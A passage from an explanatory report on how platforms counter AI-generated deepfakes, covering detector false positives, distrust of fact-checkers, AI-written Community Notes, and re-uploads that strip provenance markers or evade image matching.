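This calculation assumes that the effects multiply. If all three remedies deter the same cautious people and everyone else ignores them, the combination will work hardly better than any one of them. The calculation also assumes that the remedies are in place from the start, but two corrections that both arrive on the second day are not much better than one. The simulation used Twitter data from 2020, before the platform, now X, had its current "For You" feed, when fewer views came from accounts that people didn't follow. Some remedies, such as nudges to sharers, may have less effect where a feed supplies most of the audience.

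### Wrongful removal

Removing posts by mistake is a serious risk because even experts struggle to identify AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues classified 14 of their 500 posts as "unclear". The platform had applied an AI label to five posts in which they had seen no clear sign of AI, so either it had evidence they lacked or it was wrong.

As with jailbreak filters, false alarms add up because most posts are genuine. Among posts on risky subjects, about 11% were deepfakes. Out of 1,000 such posts, a detector that catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 10% of other posts would flag about 97 deepfakes and 89 others. If all flagged posts were removed, nearly half the removals would be mistakes. Many of the correctly flagged posts would also be harmless, since the legal definition of a deepfake can include a realistic picture of a street. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken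 deletion and is easier to undo. YouTube lets creators remove labels added by its own detection system, but not those based on more reliable markers.

### Distrust of moderators

People who think moderators are biased may ignore corrections or share a post in defiance. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults said that professional fact-checkers are biased. Community Notes requires agreement across viewpoints partly to address this distrust.

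The evidence on behaviour is more favourable than the surveys might suggest. Slaughter and colleagues expected notes to have less effect on right-leaning posts, but notes cut later reposts of those posts by 55%, compared with 42% for left-leaning posts. Chuai and colleagues found that notes worked somewhat less well on politics, health and the economy than on other subjects, but the cuts were still above 55%. Neither study could check whether people who disliked a note stopped reposting in public but continued to believe the claim.

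AI-written notes may test this trust. When one AI writer built by the Community Notes team supplies half of all helpful notes, a sceptic could reasonably suspect the company of influencing them, even though volunteers rate every one. Raters can see when AI wrote a note and have approved a great many, but they chose to take part, and it is unclear whether ordinary readers would trust the notes less if they knew.

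### Re-uploading

Anyone can save a fake and repost it after it has been labelled or deleted. Platforms also often remove the markers that identify a file as AI-generated. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the platforms, most of the original markers were gone, and only TikTok consistently added its own. Taking a screenshot also removes markers stored alongside the image. The invisible watermarks that Google and OpenAI build into the picture itself generally survived the platforms' processing, so copies of those images are easier to catch. Fakes from an open-weight model may have no watermark, because whoever runs the model can choose not to add one.

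Once raters have approved a note on an image, X can automatically attach it to other posts that contain the same image, which Slaughter and colleagues expect to reduce engagement further. A copy can then carry the note from the first minute, when a note prevents the most engagement. The data from Slaughter and colleagues predate several such changes to notes, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The method depends on recognising the image, so someone who wants to avoid the note may crop or alter the image until the match fails.
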